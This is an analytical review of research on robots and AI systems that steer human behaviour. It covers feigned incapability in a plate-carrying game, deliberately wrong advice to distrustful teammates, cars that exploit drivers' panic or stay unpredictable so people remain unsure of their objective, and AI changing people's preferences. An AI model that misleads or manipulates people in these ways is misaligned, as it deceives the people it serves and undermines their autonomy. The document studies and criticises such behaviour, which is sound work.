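The robot could also have done better by asking. If it brought two plates and the person brought the next two, all four would arrive and both would score higher than under the trick, with 3.2 for the robot and 3 for the person. But the robot can't get this result just by carrying plates, because a trusting person who sees it bring two will conclude that carrying is easy for it and leave the rest to it. It would have to say "your turn", and the game has no move for speaking.

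### When a rational person is misled too

In Losey and Sadigh's results, the robot can mislead a rational person or fail to, depending on what that person believed beforehand, even though the paper introduces the rational person as someone the robot cannot mislead.

A robot with cost $\theta$ scores $4 - 8\theta$ if it carries everything and $3 - \theta$ if it brings one plate and the person does the rest. The trick therefore raises its score whenever $\theta$ is above 1/7. A rational person who sees the robot bring a single plate can work this out, and can infer only that $\theta$ is between 1/7 and 1. If they thought all values equally likely at first, there is now a 22% chance that the robot is pretending and a 78% chance that its cost really is above 1/3. Their average estimate of $\theta$ is 4/7, still high enough for them to take over, so they end up with 2 points, the same as the trusting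 person.

The result changes under what Losey and Sadigh call a Boltzmann prior, in which the person starts out believing that the robot's cost of carrying plates is much more likely to be low than high. Seeing the robot bring one plate isn't enough to persuade a rational person otherwise, because a robot with a low cost would have reason to bring one too. Their mean estimate of the cost is 0.22, below the 1/3 at which they would take over, so the trick fails and the robot carries all four plates. The trusting person never considers that a robot with a low cost might bring one plate, so they estimate 0.43 and fetch the other two.

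So the person loses 2 points by trusting the robot under the Boltzmann prior and nothing under the uniform one. In the uniform case, the rational person makes no mistake, because they know that the robot may be pretending and act sensibly on the odds. I don't think this excuses the robot. A forger wrongs a buyer even if the buyer knows that some paintings on the market are fakes, weighs that risk and buys anyway. So designers can't prevent deception just by giving the planner a model of a clever person instead of a trusting one.

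### Pushing a table and balancing a pendulum

The person doesn't always lose. In a second simulation, a person and a robot push a table one metre to a goal, and each is penalised for their own effort and for the table's final distance from the goal. This is a linear-quadratic problem, because the table's motion depends linearly on the forces and the penalties are quadratic. The simulated person estimates how heavily the robot's effort is penalised, and updates that estimate whenever the robot's push differs from what they expected.

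A robot with a trusting model of this person began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person concluded that the robot cared a lot about saving effort, and took over. This gave the robot a lower total cost than either the conservative or the optimistic strategy, and also lowered the person's cost.

The starting numbers probably explain why both gained. The robot's effort really did have a high weight, averaging 5 against the person's 1, but the person began by assuming a weight of about 0.1. Pulling the table backwards moved that estimate closer to the true value, whereas bringing one plate moved a person's estimate further from it. Losey and Sadigh still describe the pull as misleading, because it suggested that the robot had no interest in the goal. Even so, the same human model led to a harmful pretence in the plate task and a crude but useful correction in the table task.

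They also ran a study in which ten volunteers used a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum upright on a moving cart. A virtual robot pushed the cart too. In five trials the robot always helped, and in the other five it began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the participant would take over. Participants worked for a larger share of the time with the unbalancing robot (t(9) = 4.8, p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < 0.05).

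Participants rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 out of 7 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the unbalancing one. Yet they were much less likely to think that the unbalancing robot shared their objective of keeping the pendulum upright (3.45 against 5.60). Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled them. This is largely right, since its reward function did favour an upright pendulum. But the function also rewarded the robot for getting participants involved, so anyone who suspected that it had a different objective was partly correct.

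The study doesn't isolate the effect of misplaced trust. The unbalancing robot followed a simple rule inspired by the trusting model, and people have a reason to work harder when a pendulum is falling, whatever they think the robot is trying to do. A merely faulty robot might have made them work just as hard.

Losey and Sadigh defend such behaviour as a remedy for over-assistance, a common problem in rehabilitation. A stroke patient whose robot does all the lifting gets little exercise, so a robot that seems reluctant may get the patient to do more. This is a good reason for the robot to help less, but not for it to mislead the patient. A therapist can say "I'm going to help less now, so that you do more", and a robot could say the same. The study didn't include a robot that said this, so it can't show whether misleading people works any better than telling them.

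### Drawing the line at misplaced trust

These results suggest that we can tell manipulation from acceptable influence by how the robot models the person. Influence would be acceptable when the robot relies on the person's best response, because the person then has a good reason to act, as when a driver brakes because a car really is entering her lane. A robot that relies on misplaced trust would be manipulating the person, as when someone fetches plates because they wrongly think the robot can't. A regulator could then check for manipulation by reading the robot's planner.

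Simulations by Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, support the idea that a robot's model of a person affects whether it manipulates them. The robot scans 15 sites for threats and advises a human teammate whether to put on heavy protective gear before going in. Their shared goals are to finish quickly and keep the person unharmed. In one version, the robot's planner assumes that a person who has lost trust in the robot ignores it and uses their own judgement, so the robot has no reason to give bad advice. In the other, the planner assumes that a distrustful person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. When trust is low, this robot gives the wrong advice so that the person will do the right thing. It also tries to lower trust further, because someone who reliably does the opposite is as useful to it as someone who reliably obeys.

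The bad advice came from an assumption in the robot's model of the person, since the robot had the same reward function in both versions and its teammate shared its goal. According to Guo and colleagues, the robot behaved better with the first model because that model represents the person as doing their own reasoning.

But the proposal needs two repairs. First, the line should depend on whether the robot relies on a false belief, rather than on whether the person makes a best response, because the trusting person also makes a best response given what they believe. Second, it should separate false beliefs from uncertainty. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) studied people and robot arms building block towers together, where the person doesn't know whether the robot can reach every block or only the nearest ones. Showing what it can do takes the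 robot time, so in a short task the team may score more if a capable robot behaves exactly as a limited one would. In studies with 43 participants in total, people earned more in short interactions with robots that hid their abilities in this way, and rated them about as highly as robots that didn't. The robot left its partner uncertain but had no incentive to mislead them, because the two shared every point. That seems harmless, so the line should allow it.

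### Threats

If influence is acceptable when it works through a person's reasons and unacceptable when it works through their errors, then a credible threat counts as acceptable, because someone can give in to it without being mistaken about anything.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a mild threat of this kind on real people. They were trying to solve a form of the freezing robot problem in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle will always stop, and so never let it pass. Their small vehicle follows the solution to a game called Sequential Chicken. Whenever it and a pedestrian are on course to meet, it chooses at random between full speed and half speed. It becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that it won't, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let it go first.

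In the experiment, 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take small steps, and a passenger could cut the power. Participants read in their instructions that the vehicle might slow down for them or try to pass in front. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. The pattern of yielding fitted the game well, but people behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about three seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss or trusting the passenger to step in.

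The passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger, and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. They had noticed that the vehicle was less of a threat than it appeared. This case shows a problem with using false beliefs as the test for manipulation. A vehicle that would always stop in time but behaves as if it might not would count as manipulative, while a far more dangerous vehicle that really might hit someone would not, because the belief it relies on is true.

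The player with less to lose also has an advantage in the game. When one player is stronger, as a car is against a pedestrian, the solution has the stronger player yield less often while the weaker one yields as often as before. The car therefore wins more encounters, even though the pedestrian responds sensibly every time. Carroll and colleagues point out that coercion can appeal to those who use it because its results may be more certain than those of manipulation. A planner that assumes people will make their best response is well suited to finding chances to coerce them. At most, then, the line separates manipulation from other kinds of influence, and a robot on the acceptable side of it may still be coercing people.

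### When the model is wrong about the person

A robot's planner uses a model of an imagined person. If the real person differs from that model, the model may not explain why the robot's influence worked.

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated car a model that assumed other drivers would respond to it in the best way for themselves, then tested it with simulated drivers who didn't fit the model. Some had blind spots or looked only one step ahead. One drove slowly and stopped if another car came close behind, like a panicking beginner. Another was aggressive and tried to stay in front of self-driving cars. The robot's predictions were often wrong, but its merges often worked. It expected the aggressive driver to slow down more than they did, merged in front of them, and got a higher reward than a robot whose model came from data on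 how drivers behaved. When it merged with the slower drivers, including the one who panicked, it got an even higher reward than with the driver its model described.

So a planner could predict that a driver will sensibly decide to make room, but get its gap because she panics and freezes. Its model would pass the proposed test even though the influence worked through her panic. The score wouldn't reveal this either, because it records only that she slowed down. The designers may not have intended to exploit anyone's panic, but if they find out that the car does so and keep it on the road, they can no longer use the model's assumptions as a defence.

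A robot can also make the opposite mistake and plan for a trusting person when its partner is wary. In the plate game, the robot and the person choose their moves simultaneously. If the person refuses to take over in the second round while the robot also waits, only one plate arrives and the robot scores 0.8. The robot therefore does better by feigning a limit than by carrying everything only if the person is more than 80% likely to fall for it. Losey and Sadigh found a similar result in the table-pushing task, where the robot that assumed a trusting person could do worse than the others if the person never learned from its actions. They advise a robot that is unsure of its partner to assume the person learns quickly, because it then makes fewer of these misleading moves.

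A robot's wrong assumption about people can also leave them worse off. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, trust began at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simulated people used their own judgement whenever they distrusted the robot. A robot that modelled them correctly ended with an average score of −711 and trust of 0.48. Another robot assumed they would do the opposite of what it recommended, so it gave deliberately bad advice to people who would not reverse it. Its average score was −809, and trust fell to 0.22.

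Judging the planner is therefore separate from judging what happened to the person. The robot's model of the person is good evidence of what the robot was built to exploit, but finding out whether the person acted on a reason or an error requires studying the person.

### Robots without an explicit human model

People can inspect a robot's planner only if it contains a model of the person that they can read. Ghose and colleagues list newer methods in which robots infer people's strategies from repeated encounters, or use recorded data to learn how to influence them, without a researcher first writing a reward function for the person.

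The robot in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) learns to influence others in this way. One neural network compresses the record of the last encounter into a few numbers, called the latent strategy, that represent how the other agent will act next time. Another chooses actions that maximise the robot's reward over many encounters, including by changing that strategy. Xie and colleagues imagine a car that first establishes trust with a speeding driver and later slows the driver down near roadworks. Nothing in the networks is labelled as the driver's reasons or beliefs, so someone inspecting them couldn't easily tell whether the driver would be right to trust the car.

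In the demonstration, a robot using the method played air hockey against another robot, which always aimed away from where its last shot had been blocked. The learning robot earned a bonus for blocking on the left, and it got its opponent to shoot left 41% of the time. It did this by exploiting the opponent's fixed habit, rather than by giving it a reason to shoot left or a false belief. The evidence doesn't extend to people, because the full method was too brittle to play against them. A simpler version that did not try to influence its opponent blocked 29 of 40 shots by a human expert.

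Self-driving cars can learn to rely on people's reactions without any data about people. In self-play, a driving program practises in simulated traffic among copies of itself. When Swamy and colleagues tested learning without a human model in 2019, it needed far more data than the other methods and still did badly. Self-play has since produced capable drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a driving program on a map of Tartu, Estonia. In 63 tests, two cars run by the program approached a junction on course to collide, but they never collided. In 59% of the tests, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome only once, so the cars had apparently developed their own convention. Sisask and colleagues also found that the program relied too heavily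 on other vehicles to cooperate.

A program trained by self-play has learned that others make room, but only from copies that share its habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that self-play can produce effective but alien conventions that don't suit people, and found that adding 30 minutes of human driving data helped. That may make the cars easier to drive beside, but it doesn't show whether a car gets people to make room by giving them reasons or by misleading them.

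Self-play could in principle teach a car to mislead without anyone programming it to. Sisask and colleagues gave their simulated cars different penalties for crashing, so that some avoided collisions above all else and others largely ignored them. No car could see another's penalty, so a careful car might learn to drive like a reckless one to make others keep clear. They don't report that this happened, but the incentive resembles the one in the plate game.

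To study a system whose workings are hidden, Carroll and colleagues describe changing how the world responds to its actions and checking whether its behaviour adapts. For a robot that influences people, the most useful change is to what those people know. Researchers could run the robot among simulated people who know its objective, then among people who have to guess it, and compare how both sides behave. Losey and Sadigh's plate game already contains this comparison. The robot carries every plate when the person knows its objective, so its gain from bringing only one depends entirely on the person not knowing that objective. A driver who knew exactly what a merging car was trying to do would probably still brake, but so would a driver who was being threatened, so the comparison can reveal deception but not coercion.

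## May a robot steer people for their own good?

A rehabilitation robot may be designed to appear reluctant so that a stroke patient does more of the lifting. Its designers, unlike those of a car that jumps the queue, can say that it misleads the patient for the patient's own benefit. Interfering with people for their own good is called paternalism, and philosophers have long disagreed about when it is justified.

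The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you believe it will make them better off. Lying counts as interference, so the reluctant robot is acting paternalistically. A therapist who says "I'm going to help less now" and waits for the patient to agree is not, because the patient has consented.

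### Nudges and paternalism

Critics influenced by Kant object that paternalism treats an adult as a means to her own good, when she is entitled to make her own decisions, including bad ones. Defenders reply that people often fail to get what they themselves want. A weak paternalist would interfere only with how a person pursues her goals, while a strong paternalist would sometimes overrule the goals too. Both would restrain a man who is about to jump out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground. Only the strong paternalist would restrain him if he were jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous.

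The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a milder approach, the nudge, which changes only how choices are presented, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. For example, an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave whenever they like. Road engineers can paint lane lines closer together at a sharp bend, so that drivers feel they are going faster than they are and slow down. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian paternalism, because it leaves people free to choose while steering them towards what they themselves consider good.

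The lane lines work through an illusion, and Sunstein's list of nudges includes both GPS directions and subliminal messages about healthy food. Calling something a nudge therefore doesn't settle whether it is manipulation. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* also describes stricter thinkers, the antipaternalists, who believe that evidence of people's mistakes justifies at most helping them to choose better, so they could welcome a robot that teaches people but not one that merely steers them.

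### Robots that encourage charity

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners to treat other people better. Such a robot might smile when a child shares a toy and look disappointed when the child refuses. It might notice a free evening in its owner's diary and suggest volunteering to teach adults to read. It might also tap a parent who is working, to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for hours.

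Most of these nudges benefit somebody other than the person nudged, so they need a defence other than paternalism. Borenstein and Arkin base theirs on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that everyone should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. Rawls also held that everyone's well-being depends on cooperation. If the world would be better with more people acting on these principles, and robots could encourage people to share and give, there is a case for building such robots.

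The argument has a gap, because Rawls wrote his principles for a society's institutions, such as its tax system, and applying them to a robot that frowns at a child needs further justification. He also gave liberty priority, so a robot that promoted fairness by wearing down its owner's freedom to decide would fit his theory badly. Borenstein and Arkin say they use Rawls mainly as an illustration, and they don't give a final verdict.

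Borenstein and Arkin consider several objections. Deliberately manipulating a rational adult seems disrespectful even when the motive is kind, and anyone who learns how to nudge people towards charity can use the same techniques to sell them things. Some people would also find it repugnant for a machine to try to improve their character. Borenstein and Arkin reply that a robot is at least easier to undo than some biomedical attempts at moral improvement, because its owner can switch it off.

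That reply depends on the robot having a switch. They compare three designs:

- With "opt in", the robot nudges only in ways that the owner has chosen.
- With "opt out", it nudges by default until the owner changes the setting.
- With "no way out", the owner can avoid the nudges only by not buying or not using the robot.

An owner who opts in has consented, so the nudges no longer meet the definition of paternalism. The opt-out design has a weaker claim to consent, since defaults work largely because people don't make a decision. The third design would need a justification strong enough for a law, such as protecting other people from serious harm, and encouraging donations to charity falls far short of that standard.

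Consent to being nudged also doesn't make every method acceptable. Borenstein and Arkin suggest in *Nudging for Good* that a robot could show "sad eyes" when its owner declines to donate, and observe that a donation is more likely if the robot can detect a "vulnerable moment" to ask. Yet their ten questions for judging a nudge include whether the person is aware of it, whether it engages rational thinking, and whether the person is especially vulnerable to manipulation. The sad eyes do badly on the question about rational thinking, because the robot isn't sad and an owner who gives money to cheer it up is acting on a false belief. The robot could instead explain what the charity does and ask whether she wants to contribute.

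### Steering a partner in a cooking game

Engineers have built systems that steer people towards better performance at a task. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and cook soup from three onions or tomatoes, then plate and deliver it. People often coordinate badly in this game, so a planner that assumes they respond optimally to their partner would predict their actions poorly.

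Hong and colleagues instead trained their agent on recordings of people playing with each other. The agent learned to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Because each estimate builds on the estimate for the next situation, the agent can combine parts of different games. In one recording, a player puts an unwanted plate on the counter. In another, a player picks up a nearby plate and serves the soup. The agent learns from the second recording that having a plate within a partner's reach is valuable, and the equation extends that value to putting one there. The agent can therefore learn to pass plates even if nobody in the recordings did so on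 purpose. The method also lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data, so that the agent is less likely to choose untested moves.

The training data came from 25 games. In five of them, one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, and the other player didn't know this. The researchers gave the agent new tasks by changing the rewards. Soup counted double in one kitchen if the human delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played, with 30 games for each kitchen and method. The agent earned more than both a program trained by self-play and programs that imitated human players. In one game, it left a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup.

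A second experiment used kitchens where players could get in each other's way. Like the air-hockey robot, this agent estimated its partner's latent strategy, but it kept updating the estimate during the game. When its partner seemed to be heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. It outscored versions without a separate model of the partner's strategy.

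Hong and colleagues wanted to show that the gains came from changes in the human's behaviour. They point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weak evidence, because a game starts with an empty pot and people improve with practice. A second check, in which they replaced the human with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, is more convincing. All the methods then scored about the same, so the agent's advantage seemed to depend on having a partner it could influence.

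### Teaching someone to control a robot arm

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) tried to make people more skilled. Someone who steers a robot arm for the first time has a mistaken idea of how it moves, and corrects that idea while watching the arm. The robot can affect what they see, and therefore how fast they learn.

Write $m_H$ for the person's current idea of how the arm moves and $m^*$ for the truth. The arm's actual motion $u$ blends the person's command $u_H$ with the robot's own correction. For teaching, the planner uses this reward:

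$$r_R = -\lVert m_H - m^* \rVert^2 - \lVert u - u_H \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the person's error and the second penalises interference, so the robot has a reason to stop interfering once the person understands the arm. To plan its actions, the robot also needs to predict how $m_H$ will change. The researchers trained a neural network to do this, using recordings of 12 people learning to control the arm without help.

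The robot exaggerated the arm's faults. Suppose the arm drifts 10 centimetres to the left on every movement. A beginner expects no drift at first, and after each movement she corrects her expectation by 30% of the difference between the drift she expected and the drift she saw. After two ordinary movements, she expects a drift of 5.1 centimetres. If the robot doubles the drift, she expects 10.2 centimetres after two movements, which is almost right. The robot then has to stop exaggerating, because a third exaggerated movement would raise her expectation to about 13 centimetres.

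In the study, ten other people used hand gestures to guide a real arm around a diamond pattern on a table. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift in one of two directions. Each person practised with one drift while the robot taught them and with the other while it didn't, in varying order. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with teaching (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). But teaching made no significant difference to how well they thought they performed (p = 0.689) or understood the arm (p = 0.299).

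The participants each spent only a few minutes with each version of the arm, and the researchers didn't bring them back to see whether the skill lasted. They also didn't test simply telling people that the arm drifts to the left. The method involves some deception, too. The researchers assume in their model that the learner attributes everything the arm does to her own command and the arm's physics, so for a while she sees a larger fault than the real one. She ends up with a more accurate belief, as the simulated person did when Losey and Sadigh's robot pulled the table backwards. A driving instructor who exaggerates a skid does much the same, but the pupil knows that it is a lesson. The robot could announce that it was going to exaggerate, although nobody has shown that the method would work as well if it did.

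### What the person is left with

Both systems are meant to have effects that outlast the intervention. Tian and colleagues found that in all but one of their simulations the teaching robot stopped intervening once the learner understood the arm, and Hong and colleagues hoped that a partner whose path was blocked often enough would stop trying to fetch onions. But the operator learns something true about the arm, which she can use on other tasks and when the robot isn't correcting her, while the cook learns only that someone keeps standing in front of the onions, and nothing about the value of tomatoes. If onions became the more valuable ingredient the next day, she might keep avoiding them out of habit.

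Passing a plate falls between the two. It fits Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, since the cook can ignore the plate. She may also learn that she is better placed to deliver. Blocking isn't a nudge because it takes an option away, at least for a while.

The cook's "mistake" is also questionable. All soups are worth the same in the ordinary game, but Hong and colleagues doubled the value of tomato soup and described people who kept playing for the ordinary reward as behaving "very suboptimally". Such a person may be playing well by the rules she knows. If she wants the highest score and hasn't heard about the bonus, her error is about means, and telling her about the bonus would correct it. None of the game's six actions is speaking, so the agent had to use its body, but a kitchen robot with a loudspeaker could tell her. If she doesn't care about the bonus, the agent is getting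 her to work for an objective that somebody else chose, rather than acting for her good.

Hong and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They call influence a "double-edged sword", since an agent can act as a coach when it knows more than people do, but can make them worse off if it has the wrong objective. Their example is recommendation systems that waste people's time and polarise them, and they want future agents to account for their uncertainty about what people value. That would help if designers trying to serve the user had misjudged what she wanted, but not if they had deliberately given the robot an objective that suited someone else.

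### When the robot changes what people want

Tian and colleagues also simulated a robot that "knows best". A person wants to put an object in one of three trays and hasn't noticed that only one has room. The robot pushes the arm towards that tray until the person changes their mind. The paper describes this as influencing the person's goal, but anyone who puts something in a tray presumably wants it to fit, so even a weak paternalist could approve. A robot that changes somebody's ends is much harder to judge, because the change itself may be the only reason the person approves of it.

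Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. Most methods for making AI systems do what people want assume that a person's reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's actions can change. A designer then has to decide whose evaluation counts. Three of the options are:

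$$\sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{start}}}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}(s_t, a_t)$$

What a person wants may change while a robot is steering her. We can judge the whole interaction by what she wanted at the start, judge each moment by what she wants at that moment, or judge the whole interaction by what she wants at the end.

In one example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Exercise energises her, and in that state she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the trainer leaves her alone, she goes back to being tired. Over ten days, the totals are:

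| Who judges | Never nudge | Nudge every day |
|---|---|---|
| Diana as she was at the start | +100 | −1,000 |
| Diana as she is each day | +100 | +800 |
| Diana as she is at the end | +100 | +1,000 |

The first standard forbids the nudges and the other two require them. Many people would side with the energised Diana. But Carroll and colleagues also describe Bob, whose AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but he would want more if he became a conspiracy theorist. His numbers are the same as Diana's, so any rule based only on the numbers must either let the system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or stop it from nudging Diana.

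The obvious difference is that Bob's later preferences rest on false beliefs. A system that tracked whether people's beliefs were true could tell the cases apart, but Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning preferences don't separate them from beliefs, moods and biases. Checking beliefs for accuracy also can't settle every case. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. He needn't be wrong about any fact before or after. Under the standard based on his original wishes, the assistant should keep him writing poetry indefinitely, however miserable he becomes.

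Some philosophers would appeal to an idealised self, who is calm, impartial and fully informed. An idealised Diana might approve of the nudges and an idealised Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories, which seems right in both cases. But it is hard to find out what these idealised selves would want. A system could infer it from ordinary behaviour only if it had an exact model of how each person's biases distort their choices, and researchers have shown that it can't in general learn such a model from behaviour alone. Observing it directly would require putting Diana into a state of mind that no real person reaches. In practice, a designer would have to guess, and might well assume that the idealised Diana shares the designer's own views.

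Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between a person's different selves. A system may influence a person only if, in every state of mind she could reach, she would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer, because Diana objects when she is tired. All eight standards they compare either allow influence that seems wrong or risk forbidding influence that seems helpful.

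Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that following the cautious rule would often mean doing nothing, and that systems which interact with people can't avoid shaping their preferences anyway. They propose limits on this influence instead. One limit is that the person, judging by her final preferences, must not regret too much of what happened. This permits Diana's nudges and protects the reluctant poet from being pushed into a life he would hate, though it leaves his greatest ambition unfulfilled. It doesn't protect Bob, because he looks back with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in accurate beliefs, and Bob's protection would depend entirely on that requirement.

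These cases bear on Borenstein and Arkin's proposal because a robot that made its owner more empathetic would likewise leave the owner glad of the change. Borenstein and Arkin doubt that robots can change anyone's character in the near future, though they expect robots to succeed at changing moods, attitudes and short-term behaviour. If robots do become able to change character, an owner's later gratitude will be poor evidence that the robot was right to try.

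Asking people in advance avoids some of the difficulty. When Diana is energised, she can tell her trainer to ignore the complaints she makes when she is tired, and the nudges then carry out her own plan. But Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't always settle whether to follow a person's earlier or later request. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant could remind her of the first request and then place the order, which leaves the decision with her. However, she may have asked for a flat refusal because reminders don't work on her. Refusing restricts her little as long as she can order the burger on her own phone. It would be much harder to justify for a care robot that did all the cooking for someone who couldn't leave the house.

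## What happens when people learn how the robot behaves?

A driver who brakes the first time a robot car merges in front of her may react differently the tenth time. Most of the planners described so far don't account for this, because their models of human behaviour predict the same response to a manoeuvre however often the driver has seen it.

### Thirty-six encounters with the same car

Sagheb and colleagues tested how long a car's influence lasts. They used a leader-follower planner like the one from 2016, with the short reward function quoted earlier, which favours slowing the driver down. Participants met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress and lost them for leaving the road or crashing. A crash took 100 points from a participant but only 10 from the car, so people had more reason than the car to back down.

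In an online study, 45 people watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Between the first encounter and the last, they shifted significantly towards passing (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The shift was significant on the highway (Z = −4.583, p < 0.001) and at the intersection (Z = −3.838, p < 0.001), but not at the roundabout (Z = −1.155, p = 0.248), where people rarely yielded even at first. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that participants already thought they had the right of way there.

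Another ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They got significantly further along the road in their last encounters than in their first (t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001). This held in all three settings, including the roundabout (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001), so the exception applies only to the online group.

The drivers acted as if they had learned how the robot car behaved. In the simulator they anticipated its moves and avoided it, while the online participants increasingly ignored it. In case the drivers were just getting better at using the simulator, the researchers had them practise without the robot until they reached expert scores. But no comparison group met an ordinary car 36 times, so some of the change could reflect drivers growing bolder in a game where crashes hurt no one.

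In a leader-follower game, the person responds only to the robot's plan for the present encounter. After a dozen encounters with a robot car, a real driver also responds to what it usually does. If it always moves left, she can move to the right before the car starts moving. She can also ignore the car and keep going if it always backs off to avoid a crash.

### Planning for a person who learns

Sagheb and colleagues propose a human model with two layers, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly:

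$$a_H = \pi_H(s, z) \qquad z' = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, \phi) \qquad \phi' = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, \phi)$$

Here $s$ is the physical situation, $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions, and a prime marks the value at the next step. The person's action depends on the situation and on her latent strategy $z$, such as driving defensively. The strategy can change as soon as the robot acts, and $\phi$ stands for the rules by which it changes. At first her rule may be to slow down whenever the car merges, but after many merges it may be to accelerate whenever the car looks about to merge. Earlier methods either have no $\phi$ or treat it as fixed, so Sagheb and colleagues describe them as simplified versions of their own method.

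The robot can observe the positions of the cars but not $z$ or $\phi$. It keeps a belief about both, updates it after each action the person takes, and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward across all the encounters. Engineers call this problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process. Solving it exactly is often impractical because the robot would have to consider every way its beliefs might change, so the researchers used approximate solutions.

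In one of their simulations, the driver normally let the car lead, but became aggressive if it had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters. A crash made her defensive again. A car that merged every time would soon lose its influence over her, but one that merged every other time would stay within her limit and could keep slowing her at every merge. A planner with a fixed human model can't discover this policy, because it doesn't predict that merging now could make her aggressive later. Over 100 encounters, the car with the two-layer model slowed the driver more than the leader-follower car did, and had fewer collisions.

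### Influence through unpredictability

Rationing merges is one way for a robot to keep its influence. Another is to become harder to learn, which Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had already proposed. They tried adding random noise to the robot's actions and rewarding it for taking paths unlike its earlier ones. Their most effective method in simulation rewarded the robot for keeping people unsure of its objective:

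$$R_R + \lambda H(b_{i+1})$$

The belief $b_{i+1}$ is what the person will think at the next encounter about how the robot coordinates with people, including whether it is trying to avoid collisions at all. $H$ is the entropy of that belief, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This robot is rewarded for increasing the person's uncertainty about it, whereas the probing cars were rewarded for reducing their own uncertainty about the driver. The 2022 paper says openly that robots may "mislead" people so that they cannot fully anticipate what the robot will do. In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues presented the same method as a one-step-ahead approximation to their two-layer planner.

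Researchers compared two versions of a drone that flew across the path of 11 people as they walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks for a tower. Each person met the two versions 25 times. The ordinary version always gave way when the person came within a set distance, while the unpredictable one switched at random between giving way at a larger distance and at a smaller one. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from people (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), which the researchers counted as greater influence.

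People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the ordinary drone, but the increase in the time the drone spent reversing was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that the unpredictable drone had more influence overall is therefore stronger than the evidence that the ordinary drone's influence faded. The study also didn't include a drone that always waited until the smaller distance, so it can't show whether the unpredictable drone had more influence because it was unpredictable or because it sometimes waited until that distance.

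A larger study tested the full planner. Twenty people drove beside three versions of a simulated car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the leader-follower planner, one added random noise to it, and one used the two-layer model. All three influenced people at first, but only the two-layer car kept doing so. In both settings, people made less progress beside it than beside either of the others (p < 0.001). It also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

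Participants found the third car harder to predict than the other two and felt they had to change their own driving more. The survey covered nothing else, so it doesn't show whether they trusted the car or minded how it drove. The noisy car's failure suggests that small random variations don't hide much. A driver can ignore some wobble in the steering if she still knows that the car will merge.

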